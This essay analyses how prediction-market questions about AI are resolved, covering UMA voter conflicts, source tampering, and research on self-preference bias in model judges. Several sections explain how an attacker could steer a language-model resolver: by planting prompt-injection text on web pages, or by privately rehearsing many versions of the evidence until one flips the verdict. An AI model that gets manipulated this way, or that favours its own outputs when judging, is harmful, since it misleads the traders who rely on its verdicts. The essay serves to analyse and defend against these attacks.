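- **A video game.** It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

Some people argue that AI has already passed every test except the game. On ability alone, that is easy to accept for the pronoun and school mathematics tests. But the question also limits how many SAT exams a model's training data may include. Developers train leading models on huge amounts of web text, which very likely includes more than ten, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used. A strict resolver therefore can't confirm that any leading model qualifies, and under the literal wording, models have become harder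 to certify as they have become better at mathematics. The limit was presumably meant to exclude systems that had memorised the exam, which a model that can prove new theorems doesn't need to do.

The Turing test has a similar problem. Commercial chatbots refuse some requests, so a judge could identify one by asking how to make a chemical weapon. A developer could probably train a model to imitate a person more closely, but the question requires somebody to build and test such a system, and companies have little commercial reason to. The Loebner competition no longer runs, so a resolver would have to decide whether some other test was equivalent.

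The question also requires "a single unified system", which must not be a set of specialised programs cobbled together and should be able to explain its answers or describe what it sees in the game. That distinction was fairly clear in 2020. Today a language model could write a separate program, train it to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, and report on its progress. Resolvers might disagree about whether this is a single system using a tool or two systems. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes raise the same difficulty, since the background to Manifold's question refers to "a single AI system".

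Combining so many conditions also makes a wrong NO more likely. Suppose a system meets all four tests, the limit on exam data and the requirement of unity, and a resolver judges each of the six conditions correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will judge all six correctly only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Real errors would probably be correlated, which would raise that figure, but a resolver that requires documentary proof of every condition could do much worse.

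The question could resolve well after AI becomes general in the ordinary sense, because nobody has run the right tests or disclosed the training data. It could also resolve too early, because all four tests are short compared with most jobs, and a system could pass them but still be unable to manage a project that takes weeks. Some forecasters may be predicting when the written criteria will be met and others when AI will match their own idea of general AI, in which case the median of June 2028 combines forecasts of different events.

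## Who gains from a wrong verdict, and how could they get one?

A wrong verdict in a prediction market takes money from the traders who were right and gives it to those who were wrong. Once an outcome is clear, contracts on the losing side trade for almost nothing. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a trader buys those contracts, gets the resolver to declare the wrong outcome, and collects the full payout. A contract bought for 5 cents would pay a dollar.

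On Manifold, the creator who judges a market may also have traded in it. On Gensyn's Delphi platform, creators earn a share of the trading volume, so they gain from heavy trading whatever the verdict. People who vote on disputes may hold bets on the result. Hall's essay for a16z crypto compares these voters with the committees that decide whether a company has defaulted on its debt for the purposes of credit default swaps. Major market participants sit on those committees, and critics have complained of conflicts of interest there too.

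On questions about AI, the companies that build the systems can also gain from a wrong verdict. If a forecasting site rules that an AI has solved a famous problem, the developer can cite the ruling to customers and investors as an outside judgment. The same company might prefer a NO if reaching a milestone would bring stricter regulation. There seems to be no known case of an AI company trying to influence a resolution, so this is an inference from incentives.

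AI companies also control some of the events that people bet on. A Polymarket contract about Polymarket itself shows how this can cause disputes. According to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), traders bet on whether the company would launch its US platform before the end of 2025. In November it quietly opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as going "live". An AI developer could create the same dispute by giving a new model to a few selected customers just before a deadline.

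Companies also choose when to disclose what they have done. Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, sold some before the deadline of a market on whether it would sell, but the public found out only afterwards. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power supported NO. Similarly, if a question closes at the end of June, a laboratory that reaches the benchmark score that month can determine the verdict without lying, by choosing whether to announce the score in June or July.

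### The minerals market

The usual example of a manipulated verdict is the 2025 market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the US, which resolved YES without a deal. CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Faces Backlash as $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Bet Resolves Incorrectly* reports that the implied probability jumped from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25. Anyone who bought at 9 cents got back about eleven times what they paid. Users accused one large holder of using three accounts to vote with 5 million UMA tokens, 25% of the vote.

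Digital Money Box's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a less sinister explanation from a Polymarket user called Tenadome, who blamed negligence. Tenadome said the deciding voters were the large holders who vote in every dispute and don't trade on Polymarket, and that they ignored a clarification of the rules because they wanted their rewards and didn't want to lose part of their stake.

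A holder with 25% of the vote can't win a UMA dispute alone. Liu and colleagues give the threshold as 65%, so voters with at least another 40% must have chosen YES too. Gensyn writes that the large holder "forced" the result, but 25% also falls short of the 50% threshold that Gensyn gives for UMA.

UMA's incentives could explain why the other voters went along. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how decentralised prediction markets work, points out that voters who gain by siding with the majority won't necessarily report the truth. A large holder may therefore need only to convince the others that YES is going to win. The two accounts are more compatible than they look, since one person's manipulation could have relied on other voters cautiously siding with the expected majority.

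Polymarket acknowledged that the result of a bet on Ukraine went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

### Voters who also bet

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal published *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), an investigation of UMA's voters. According to The Defiant's summary, at least 60% of active voters had links to live Polymarket accounts, and in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract. Market Briefs puts the number of such disputes at more than 300 in a year.

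Barron's found a much higher rate. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, randomly sampled 50 Polymarket questions that had gone to a UMA vote over four months. In 36 of them, or 72%, voters had active bets on the question, and all of those voters voted the way they had bet. The gap between 20% and 72% is too big to be sampling luck, so the two newspapers must have counted different things. They may have looked at different sets of disputes or matched voting wallets to trading accounts differently.

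Voters whose votes match their bets may be sincere, since somebody who thinks the answer is YES will probably bet on YES and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the votes in question hadn't changed any outcome. But even a sincere vote is a poor independent check on the first answer if the voter has a bet. Voters' bets also affect how to read the finding by Wen and colleagues that the best models agreed with UMA on about 90% of disputed markets. In some of the remaining 10%, the model could have been right and the voters wrong.

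Voting power is also concentrated. *SoK* found that the five largest wallets had 45.6% of the votes and the top thirteen had over 65%, enough to pass any result if they voted together. Gensyn cites a 2026 finding that nine wallets had nearly half of the voting power in Polymarket disputes and voted with the winning side in almost all of them. That record is hard to interpret because wallets that large help decide which side wins.

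A single voter can apparently move a market's price before any votes are counted. Polymarket ran a market on whether President Trump would talk to President Xi in March 2026. Devor reports that the price of YES climbed to 96.5% on March 29 without any fresh news, apparently because a voter with about 10% of the vote had announced a YES on UMA's chat server. Polymarket then published a clarification that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved NO. Polymarket had presented the voters as impartial arbiters, but it apparently had more influence over the result than any of them.

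Liu and colleagues calculate when it would pay to buy a verdict. If π is the possible gain from a wrong verdict and α is the share of the vote needed to win, a market is secure only if the tokens behind the vote are worth at least

π / α

If someone could gain $20 million from a wrong verdict and needed 65% of the vote, the tokens available to vote would have to be worth about $31 million for that 65% to be worth as much as the gain. In May 2026, all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million. Liu and colleagues compared 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets with the tokens available to vote at the time and found that the possible gain was too large in 24 of them. That is under 1%, but those 24 are necessarily markets with a lot of money at stake.

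Buying the tokens would push up their price, so an attack would cost more than this suggests. But UMA penalises voters for being in the minority or missing the vote, not for being wrong. If an attacker wins, the honest voters pay the penalty, and the attacker's main loss is any fall in the token's price caused by the scandal. *SoK* points out that a lower price would make the next attack cheaper.

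Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets went to a UMA vote in the year to May 2026, though these are the ones that people argue about. In *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (July 2026), Vigna reported on a lawsuit alleging that the resolution process is open to manipulation.

### Changing the source

A language model judge holds no tokens and places no bets. But an attacker who can't buy its verdict can still change what it reads, and in some known cases this required no access to the judge.

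One Polymarket contract on territorial control in Ukraine depended on one online map, which Hall writes that somebody allegedly edited to change the outcome. According to Gensyn, an April 2026 market on the temperature in Paris depended on a single airport sensor, whose readings didn't match any other weather data for the city. A trader made more than $21,000 on the market, and the authorities began investigating whether somebody had tampered with the sensor, possibly with a hairdryer. If the allegations are true, a resolver that simply followed the named source would have got both markets wrong.

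Traders can also move what the source measures. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes research on about 16,000 five-minute bets on bitcoin's price. The researchers found bursts of buying or selling on Binance, a large exchange, in the seconds before the bets settled. They estimate that this shifted about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones over two months. A resolver could not have caught this by checking the source, because the source showed the real price.

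Using more sources should help. *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives a simple proof. Suppose a model's probability for YES is a weighted average of what its sources imply:

P = Σ wⱼpⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability implied by source j, wⱼ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Since pⱼ can't change by more than 1, tampering with source j can't move P by more than wⱼ. With ten equally weighted sources, altering one could raise P from 30% to at most 40%, so the verdict would still be NO.

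The proof assumes that the sources are independent, but sources on AI often aren't. In the MathTest example, news sites repeated the company's figure of 92%. If eight of ten sources come from the same press release, changing that release can move P by 80 percentage points. One reader of the post also objected that the scheme comes down to trusting certain sources, and that those sources could settle the question without a model. That seems right for a leaderboard score, but it is less convincing for a question about whether an AI worked on its own, where somebody has to interpret the sources.

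On questions about AI, the party with a stake in the verdict often wrote the source the judge relies on, so it doesn't need to tamper with anything. Nearly everything known about how OpenAI's agents proved the Navier–Stokes result comes from OpenAI. A company that wanted to exaggerate how independently its system worked would only have to describe the work selectively.

### Text written for the model

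Somebody can put text on a web page to influence a language model. The text may be an invented news report or, in what researchers call prompt injection, an instruction to the model. A person would probably ignore a sentence telling them how to resolve a question, but a model receives its instructions and its evidence as the same kind of input and can confuse them. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) warns that AI has also made realistic fake data easier to produce, and suggests that developers could train a resolver to be sceptical of it.

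The accuracy tests of model resolvers don't measure how well they resist manipulation. FutureSearch, Kota and Chainlink gave their models ordinary web pages, and nobody is known to have planted anything in those pages. Kota's 2026 debate experiment measured resistance indirectly, and its three models abandoned under 2% of their correct answers after reading each other's arguments.

That 2% probably understates the danger. The models agreed on most questions, so there was usually no opposing argument, and none of the arguments came from somebody trying to win a bet. A more informative test would give a team a budget and a set of forecasting questions, and count how many verdicts they could change. No one seems to have published such a test.

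Some resolvers also read market prices, which traders can move. In the Trump–Xi market, UMA's bot would have flagged a correct NO as unsafe on the evening of March 29, because one voter's announcement had pushed the price of YES to 96.5%. Moving a price can be expensive, though. The Ethereum forum post describes a failed attempt in September 2024, when a trader spent about $7 million trying to move a Polymarket price to win $1.5 million on a related contract.

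### The prompt, the training data and the host

Whoever writes the settlement prompt can favour one side before anyone has placed a bet. In a 2025 insurance experiment by Purushothama and colleagues, rewording a question changed the models' decisions in nearly every scenario. A current model would probably be harder to steer, but a question's author needs only one wording that works and can look for it before publishing.

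An obviously slanted prompt would deter traders. A subtler one might define "solved" to include any result that the developer describes as a solution. That definition could produce a wrong verdict if the developer exaggerates, even though it looks like a reasonable clarification.

Committing to a prompt on a blockchain stops its author from changing it later, but question creators often want to explain their rules after trading starts. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,549 official clarifications by creators across 185,550 Polymarket questions. Most came after the question was on the blockchain but before anybody had proposed an outcome. A clarification at that stage can repair a bad rule or help somebody's bet. A fixed prompt prevents both, which gives its author more influence and leaves any mistakes in place.

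Hall points out that training data is a less practical target because an attacker would have to plant material long in advance. If a market commits to an exact model version when it opens, the attacker would have to do this before the market existed. The risk is greater for a question that stays open for years and uses whichever model is current at the end, such as the Metaculus question on mathematical problems that runs until 2070. Anyone with a stake in the answer would have decades to publish material that later models might learn from.

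Whoever runs the model can interfere more directly. Chainlink's *AI Oracles in Prediction Markets*, a company page written at least partly by a language model, acknowledges that the operator of a central server could alter the model or its output. Gensyn's reproducible system makes such changes detectable, but only for the open models it supports.

### When traders supply the evidence

Some proposed markets are designed to let traders influence the evidence. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Gensyn, Harvard and the University of Tokyo, considers questions such as which of two AI models is better at a given task. No outside event settles such a question, so traders submit test questions with answers, and another language model checks them. Once the market has collected a set number of test questions, it scores each AI model by the fraction it answered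 correctly, then picks the winner at random, with better odds for the higher scorer.

For two models A and B, the chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)/τ))

where τ controls how much luck matters. Suppose that K is 1,000, τ is 0.1 and the models are otherwise tied. A trader who submits ten questions that A gets right and B gets wrong raises A's chance from 50% to 52.5%. A hundred such questions would raise it to 73%.

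Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader gains very little by withholding evidence if each trader holds a small enough share of it. But the proof covers only the trader's payoff inside the market, and the developer of model A might care much more about advertising the win. That developer could easily produce a hundred honest, correct questions that suit its model. Checking each question separately would not reveal the bias, which comes from how the questions were selected.

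### How much would a human vote protect?

Gensyn's proposal to require a large majority of token holders to overturn a committed model's verdict is meant to limit manipulation. For a model with error rate ε and an overturning threshold α, Gensyn's measure of vulnerability is

δ = max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

As α rises, the first term falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

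(1 − ε)(1 − α) = εα
1 − ε − α + εα = εα
α = 1 − ε

Substituting that back in gives δ = ε(1 − ε). For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 4.75%. For one that is wrong 40% of the time, the best threshold is 60% and the vulnerability is 24%. An error rate of 40% is plausible for hard questions. Kota's majority vote was wrong on 42% of the questions on which the three models disagreed, and the confidence-weighted vote was wrong on four of the ten science and technology questions.

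These percentages are hard to interpret, because δ multiplies a probability by a share of votes. It may be clearer to ask how often the final verdict would be wrong if an attacker always wanted the wrong answer and everybody else voted honestly. With a model that errs 5% of the time, the results are:

| Attacker's share of votes | 50% needed to overturn | 65% needed | 95% needed |
|---|---|---|---|
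| 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 40% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The 95% threshold is a big improvement on a simple majority if the thirteen largest UMA wallets might work together. It does worse against a single attacker with 10% of the votes, because anyone with slightly more than 5% can block every correction. The voter in the Trump–Xi market had about twice that.

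Honest voters would also have to turn up and agree almost unanimously, because overturning a model's answer would take 95% of the vote. In the dispute over Zelensky's suit, 93.25% of the vote went to "No Suit", so if a model had first answered YES, the YES would have stood. The 98.6% in the Strategy market would have been enough to overturn a model's answer.

Setting the threshold well requires an accurate estimate of ε. Suppose an operator measures an error rate of 5% on sports and elections, sets the threshold at 95%, and then uses the system for AI questions on which the model is wrong 40% of the time. The vulnerability would be 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%, compared with 30% under a simple majority. Gensyn suggests adjusting the threshold to the model's stated confidence on each question, provided that the confidence is accurate and nobody with a bet can influence it. Wen and colleagues' results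 suggest that operators can't identify the risky questions from the rules alone. When they asked models to predict from a market's rules whether somebody would dispute the outcome, the best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

The pattern of errors matters too. Gensyn extends the formula to questions with several possible answers, using ε* for the largest chance of an error that a particular attacker could profit from:

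δ = ε*(1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε*)

Suppose the question is which of five companies will have the top-ranked model at the end of the year, and the resolver is wrong 5% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over the four wrong companies, ε* is 1.25% and the vulnerability is about 1.2%. If it always errs towards the company with the most press coverage, the vulnerability is 4.75%, nearly four times as high. Gensyn itself says that language models' errors are rarely uniform.

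Altered evidence is the most serious problem for the argument. Gensyn's definition of neutrality allows the model's answer to depend on the state of the world, which a trader can change by editing a web page. The model can therefore meet the definition and still give the answer the trader wanted. In that market ε is close to 1, and with a 95% threshold the vulnerability is about 95%. The attacker would need one altered source and slightly more than 5% of the votes. Gensyn recognises source tampering as a separate problem and leaves its full treatment to later work.

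### Can a model be bribed?

Hall writes that a model judge "can't be bribed." This is literally true, and it is an advantage over UMA's voters. A model with fixed weights doesn't acquire a position in the market halfway through or change its answer because a large holder has announced a vote. An attacker has to manipulate the evidence the model reads, and other people may notice.

But a published, fixed judge allows something that a human judge doesn't, which is private rehearsal. Anyone who knows the model and the prompt can run them on different versions of the evidence until one produces the desired verdict. If each version has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of n versions works is

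1 − 0.98ⁿ

For 100 versions, that is 87%. Running them all would cost 50 cents at half a cent per run, the figure Kota gives for UMA's bot. A failed rehearsal leaves no public trace, whereas someone who tries to bribe a person risks being reported.

An attacker can rehearse more easily against a more reproducible judge. On Gensyn's reproducible system, an attacker can know in advance what verdict a given set of evidence will produce. With a commercial model that searches the live web, the attacker can't be sure which pages the model will find or whether it will give the same answer twice. Hall values predictability in a judge, but it helps attackers as well as traders.

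Honest traders can also test the judge in advance, and may find the weakness before an attacker does. But they would have to guess which evidence someone might plant, while the attacker needs only one version that fools the judge. A trader who finds a weakness may also earn more by exploiting it than by reporting it.

Hall's claim seems right about bribery but too optimistic about manipulation. A committed model would probably be safer than a token vote when the evidence comes from several independent bodies that nobody in the market can influence, as with an election result. It offers much less protection when one interested party supplies most of the evidence. An AI company announcing a breakthrough writes the text the resolver will read, and it can test as many drafts as it likes on the same model before publishing one.

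## Do models favour themselves, their relatives or their makers?

A model's verdicts can be biased even if nobody manipulates it. Questions about AI often compare AI systems or the companies behind them, so the model resolving a question may be one of those systems or made by one of those companies. Researchers call a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves self-preference. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which models graded text, such as summaries or medical answers. A resolver mostly decides whether something happened, so only part of this evidence applies to it.

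### The first experiments

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. Each model was shown two unlabelled summaries of the same article, its own and one by another model or a person, and chose which was better.

Comparing two models' choices can reveal a bias towards their own summaries without people having to judge which summaries were better. If the models agreed about quality and GPT-4 chose its own summary over GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, GPT-3.5 would choose its own 40% of the time, and the two figures would add up to 100%. For every pair of models, the figures added up to more than 100%.

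GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After extra training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was false. The labels had no clear effect on the other set.

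These models were inconsistent judges, though. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 89% of the time.

### Are the answers simply better?

A strong model should often rank its own answers first, because they are often the best. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, warn that comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives other models' answers can suggest a bias where none exists, unless researchers also know how good the answers are. One solution is to use trusted "gold" judgments, as in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures bias as the score a model gives its own answer minus the gold score for that answer.

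Another solution is to keep the answer the same and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from 1 (best) to 8, without knowing who wrote them. For each answer,

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

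Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. This bias was only 0.97 places for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors', but these figures imply that the other judges also ranked them highly, at about second on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a much larger bias of 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

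Hiding the authors' names does little to prevent this bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The models were probably responding to style, or to the kinds of evidence an answer cites.

This may not all be bias. A model that puts a lot of weight on completeness will tend to write complete answers and score them highly, and it may be right to do so. The physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whether Sol or the other seven judged Sol's answers more accurately.

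Other experiments have found that some models underrate themselves. *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38% to +90% on Arena Hard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts. The size and even the direction of the bias seem to depend on the model and the task, so a figure from medical answers can't be used to correct for it elsewhere.

### When there is a right answer

Some studies use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which are closer to resolving a question. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legitimate self-preference, where the model's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse. Larger models and longer reasoning reduced the harmful kind, which persisted most on problems the judge itself had got wrong.

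Lack of ability could also explain that pattern, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to spot a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often judges choose their own wrong answers with how often they choose other models' wrong answers. Only 51% of the earlier findings it re-examined stayed statistically significant.

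Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve models yes-or-no questions with definite answers. Some were about instructions, such as whether a reply contained no commas. Others were about whether a program would pass a particular test, using 177 problems from a coding benchmark called LiveCodeBench. They then looked only at the failures and calculated

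ratio = (share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passed) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passed)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding problems, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the twelve models. On the instructions, nearly all the ratios were slightly above 1, but most of those differences could be due to chance.

The table shows GPT-5 and the largest model from each of the five families tested. The last column comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark without definite answers. It shows how many points out of 100 each judge added to its own score compared with a panel's marks, after allowing for how generous the judge was in general.

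| Judge | Correct verdicts on code | Ratio on code | Points added to its own HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | +1.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | −1.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | +0.2 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code and also had by far the highest ratio. Both can be true because a judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20 but makes few mistakes overall. A resolver's high accuracy across many questions can therefore hide a serious problem on the few that concern its own work.

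GPT-5's failures were mostly on hard problems, where any judge might make mistakes. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to between 1 and 2 in the two hardest groups, low enough to be due to chance. This check can't rule out a blind spot particular to one model. If GPT-5 overlooked a bug when it wrote a program, it may well overlook the same bug when it checks the program.

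Blind spots like this could skew comparisons between models in forecasting research even when no resolver reads its own text. In the FutureSearch study, Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and one of the forecasters. If it misread a rule the same way in both roles, its forecast would get credit for matching a wrong verdict, and a model from another developer that read the rule correctly would lose points.

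### Relatives and makers

In some experiments, judges also overrate text from other models in their family. Ansari and colleagues tested two models from each of four developers. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The paper notes that this average includes each model's ranking of itself, so it doesn't isolate the effect on relatives.

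The two published averages do allow a rough estimate. Let s be the advantage that a judge gives its own answer and c the advantage that it gives its relative's, both compared with judges from other families. If the family average weights all the pairings equally, then

(s + c)/2 = 1.27
s − c/7 = 1.22

The second equation includes c/7 because the relative is one of the seven other judges. Solving the two equations gives s ≈ 1.39 and c ≈ 1.16. A model's relative therefore gave its answer most of the advantage that the model gave itself, so replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with its sibling GPT-5.6 Terra would not provide an independent judge of Sol's answers.

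*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge text about images, found something similar but weaker. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen gave one another higher scores than expected in nine of twelve cases. Twelve coin tosses would produce nine or more heads about 7% of the time.

None of this shows that models favour other models from the same company. On HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B lowered each other's scores, by 1.5 and 2.0 points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 1.9 points to GPT-5's score, more than it added to its own. Similar writing habits would explain such results better than a shared developer would.

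A model that favoured its developer on factual questions would pose a different problem. In the dispute over how much of the Navier–Stokes proof OpenAI's agents did on their own, a resolver built on an OpenAI model might accept the company's account more readily than one built on Claude, perhaps because its training data contained more of OpenAI's announcements. The experiments on summaries, code and medical answers don't show whether this happens, because none of them tested how a model decides a disputed fact about its developer.

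Ansari and colleagues' method would adapt well to testing whether models favour their makers. Researchers could write files of evidence about claimed AI results, copy each file with a different company's name, and give both versions to models from several developers. If Claude answered YES on 70% of the files that named Anthropic and 60% of those that named OpenAI, the gap would be 10 percentage points. Some of that gap might be justified, since one company's announcements may deserve more trust. If other developers' models showed a gap of 4 points on the same files, the remaining 6 points would be Claude's bias towards Anthropic.

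Many questions would leave little room for such favouritism. Whether Anthropic was a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026 depends on official notices, which Claude could read as well as any other model. There is more room when the criteria contain a word open to interpretation, like "autonomously", and the company itself wrote most of the evidence.

### Events after the training data ends

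A model's training data contains nothing from after its knowledge cut-off. A model with a cut-off in mid-2026 has learned from many pages that call the Riemann hypothesis unsolved and from none that call it proved. If somebody asks the model whether an AI has proved the hypothesis, and the model doesn't search, it will probably answer NO.

Searching gives the model new evidence, but old expectations can still affect how much it takes to change the answer. By Bayes' rule,

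new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true / how likely it is if the claim is false)

Suppose a model's training data suggests a 0.1% chance that an AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The model then finds a news report of a proof, and such a report is 100 times as likely if the proof is real. The chance rises to only 9%. A second, independent report would raise it to 91%. Some doubt is reasonable, because people have announced many false proofs of the hypothesis. Still, a resolver with outdated expectations will lean towards NO, most strongly when AI is advancing fastest. The same resolver might reject a genuine leaderboard because the top models' names don't appear in its training data.

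The gap between Nel's and Kota's results suggests that search helps a lot, but the two tested different models, and probably few of their questions were about AI. Search results can also be out of date, as they were on the S&P 500 question.

Search therefore helps only if it returns recent pages and the model takes their dates into account. It should correct nearly all such errors about the Riemann hypothesis, which received wide news coverage, and fewer about a score on a little-known benchmark. Measuring its effect properly would require running the same model with and without search on AI questions from after its training cut-off.

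### When another model produced the score

A resolver can read a leaderboard correctly and still repeat another model's mistake. Some benchmarks can be marked without judgment. LiveCodeBench, for example, normally runs each program against a set of tests. But when the answers are paragraphs of text, the organisers often use a language model as the grader. If a forecasting question depends on the resulting score, the grader has already partly determined the answer.

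HealthBench graders check medical conversations against 48,562 criteria, and the benchmark includes a test of how well a grader agrees with physicians. Pombal and colleagues report that all five models on their reference panel scored above 0.6 on this test, where 1 is perfect agreement, and that the benchmark's creators regard scores in this range as solid. Such scores still leave plenty of room for error when a question has a sharp threshold. If the panel gave GPT-5 a 57 and GPT-5 added its usual 4.6 points when marking itself, a question about whether GPT-5 would reach 60 would resolve NO on the panel's marks and YES on GPT-5's own.

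We still don't know how well the models agree with physicians on the doctors' questions that Ansari and colleagues used. Ansari and colleagues cite a review which found that OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medical AI benchmarking, and in their own results OpenAI's two models showed the largest self-preference. They also found that doubling the length of an answer went with a gain of 1.3 places in the ranking, so a developer could raise its model's position in such a ranking by making its answers longer.

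The research on rating text applies directly to these graders, because they rate text. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of models from five families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Such a panel helps only if the organisers use one, because a resolver normally sees the final score and not the individual marks.

### Delphi's first markets

Gensyn's Delphi platform took bets on AI models before it took bets on elections and sports. Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi* describes a version in which traders bought stakes in openly available models as the models competed on benchmarks. People who held stakes in the winner received test tokens with no real value.

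Gensyn's *What is Delphi?* explains how a judge model was to decide the winner. The competing models answered questions from a pool over several rounds. The judge scored each answer using a prompt that listed criteria such as correctness and quality of explanation. Traders could adjust their stakes as the scores came in, and the market settled after the last round. In another version of the page, Gensyn says only that Delphi evaluates the models against a benchmark, and doesn't mention a judge.

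Gensyn planned to run the judge on its reproducible system, but reproducible scores can still be unfair. If the judge and two of the competitors were Qwen models, the judge could have favoured those two in every round, and anyone who repeated the computation would have got the same biased result. The risk is higher in a market like this because "quality of explanation" is a judgment about writing, and many open models belong to a few large families.

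The judge on today's Delphi usually has to decide an outside fact, such as who won a match, and self-preference matters much less there.

### Claude's estimate of Claude's share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Claude produced the figure, which appeared with Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post meant to show the public how much of AI research is now done by AI. Somebody might write a forecasting question about this kind of number.

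*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own AI research. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks. A separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for work that AI does entirely alone. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from general instructions and people only supervise. The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI, where Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed a new way to track this automation.

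Anthropic found that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but that none of the work was at level 5. IT之家 reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, while Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives the starting share as 1%, in March.

These ratings fall somewhere between judging text and deciding facts. Whether a person or Claude led a task is a fact, but the rater had to infer it from written records, some of which Claude may have written. The experiments on medical answers give limited grounds for suspicion. When Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored their own answers from 0 to 5, their scores were within 0.1 points of the other judges' scores. They favoured their own answers when ranking, but Anthropic's method doesn't involve ranking.

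The change since February also limits how much the rater could have overstated Claude's share. If it had wrongly marked 5% of the tasks Claude didn't lead as led by Claude, a true share of 22% would have come out as 26%. But the same error rate would have produced a figure of at least 5% in February, when Anthropic measured less than 1%. An error rate that high is plausible only if the rater, the records or the tasks changed in between. The tasks could have changed in a way that raised the error rate, because the rater would probably make mistakes most often where people and Claude shared the work closely, and there was presumably less of that in February.

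Outsiders can't settle the matter yet. Anthropic calls the measurements prototypes that still need independent verification, and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

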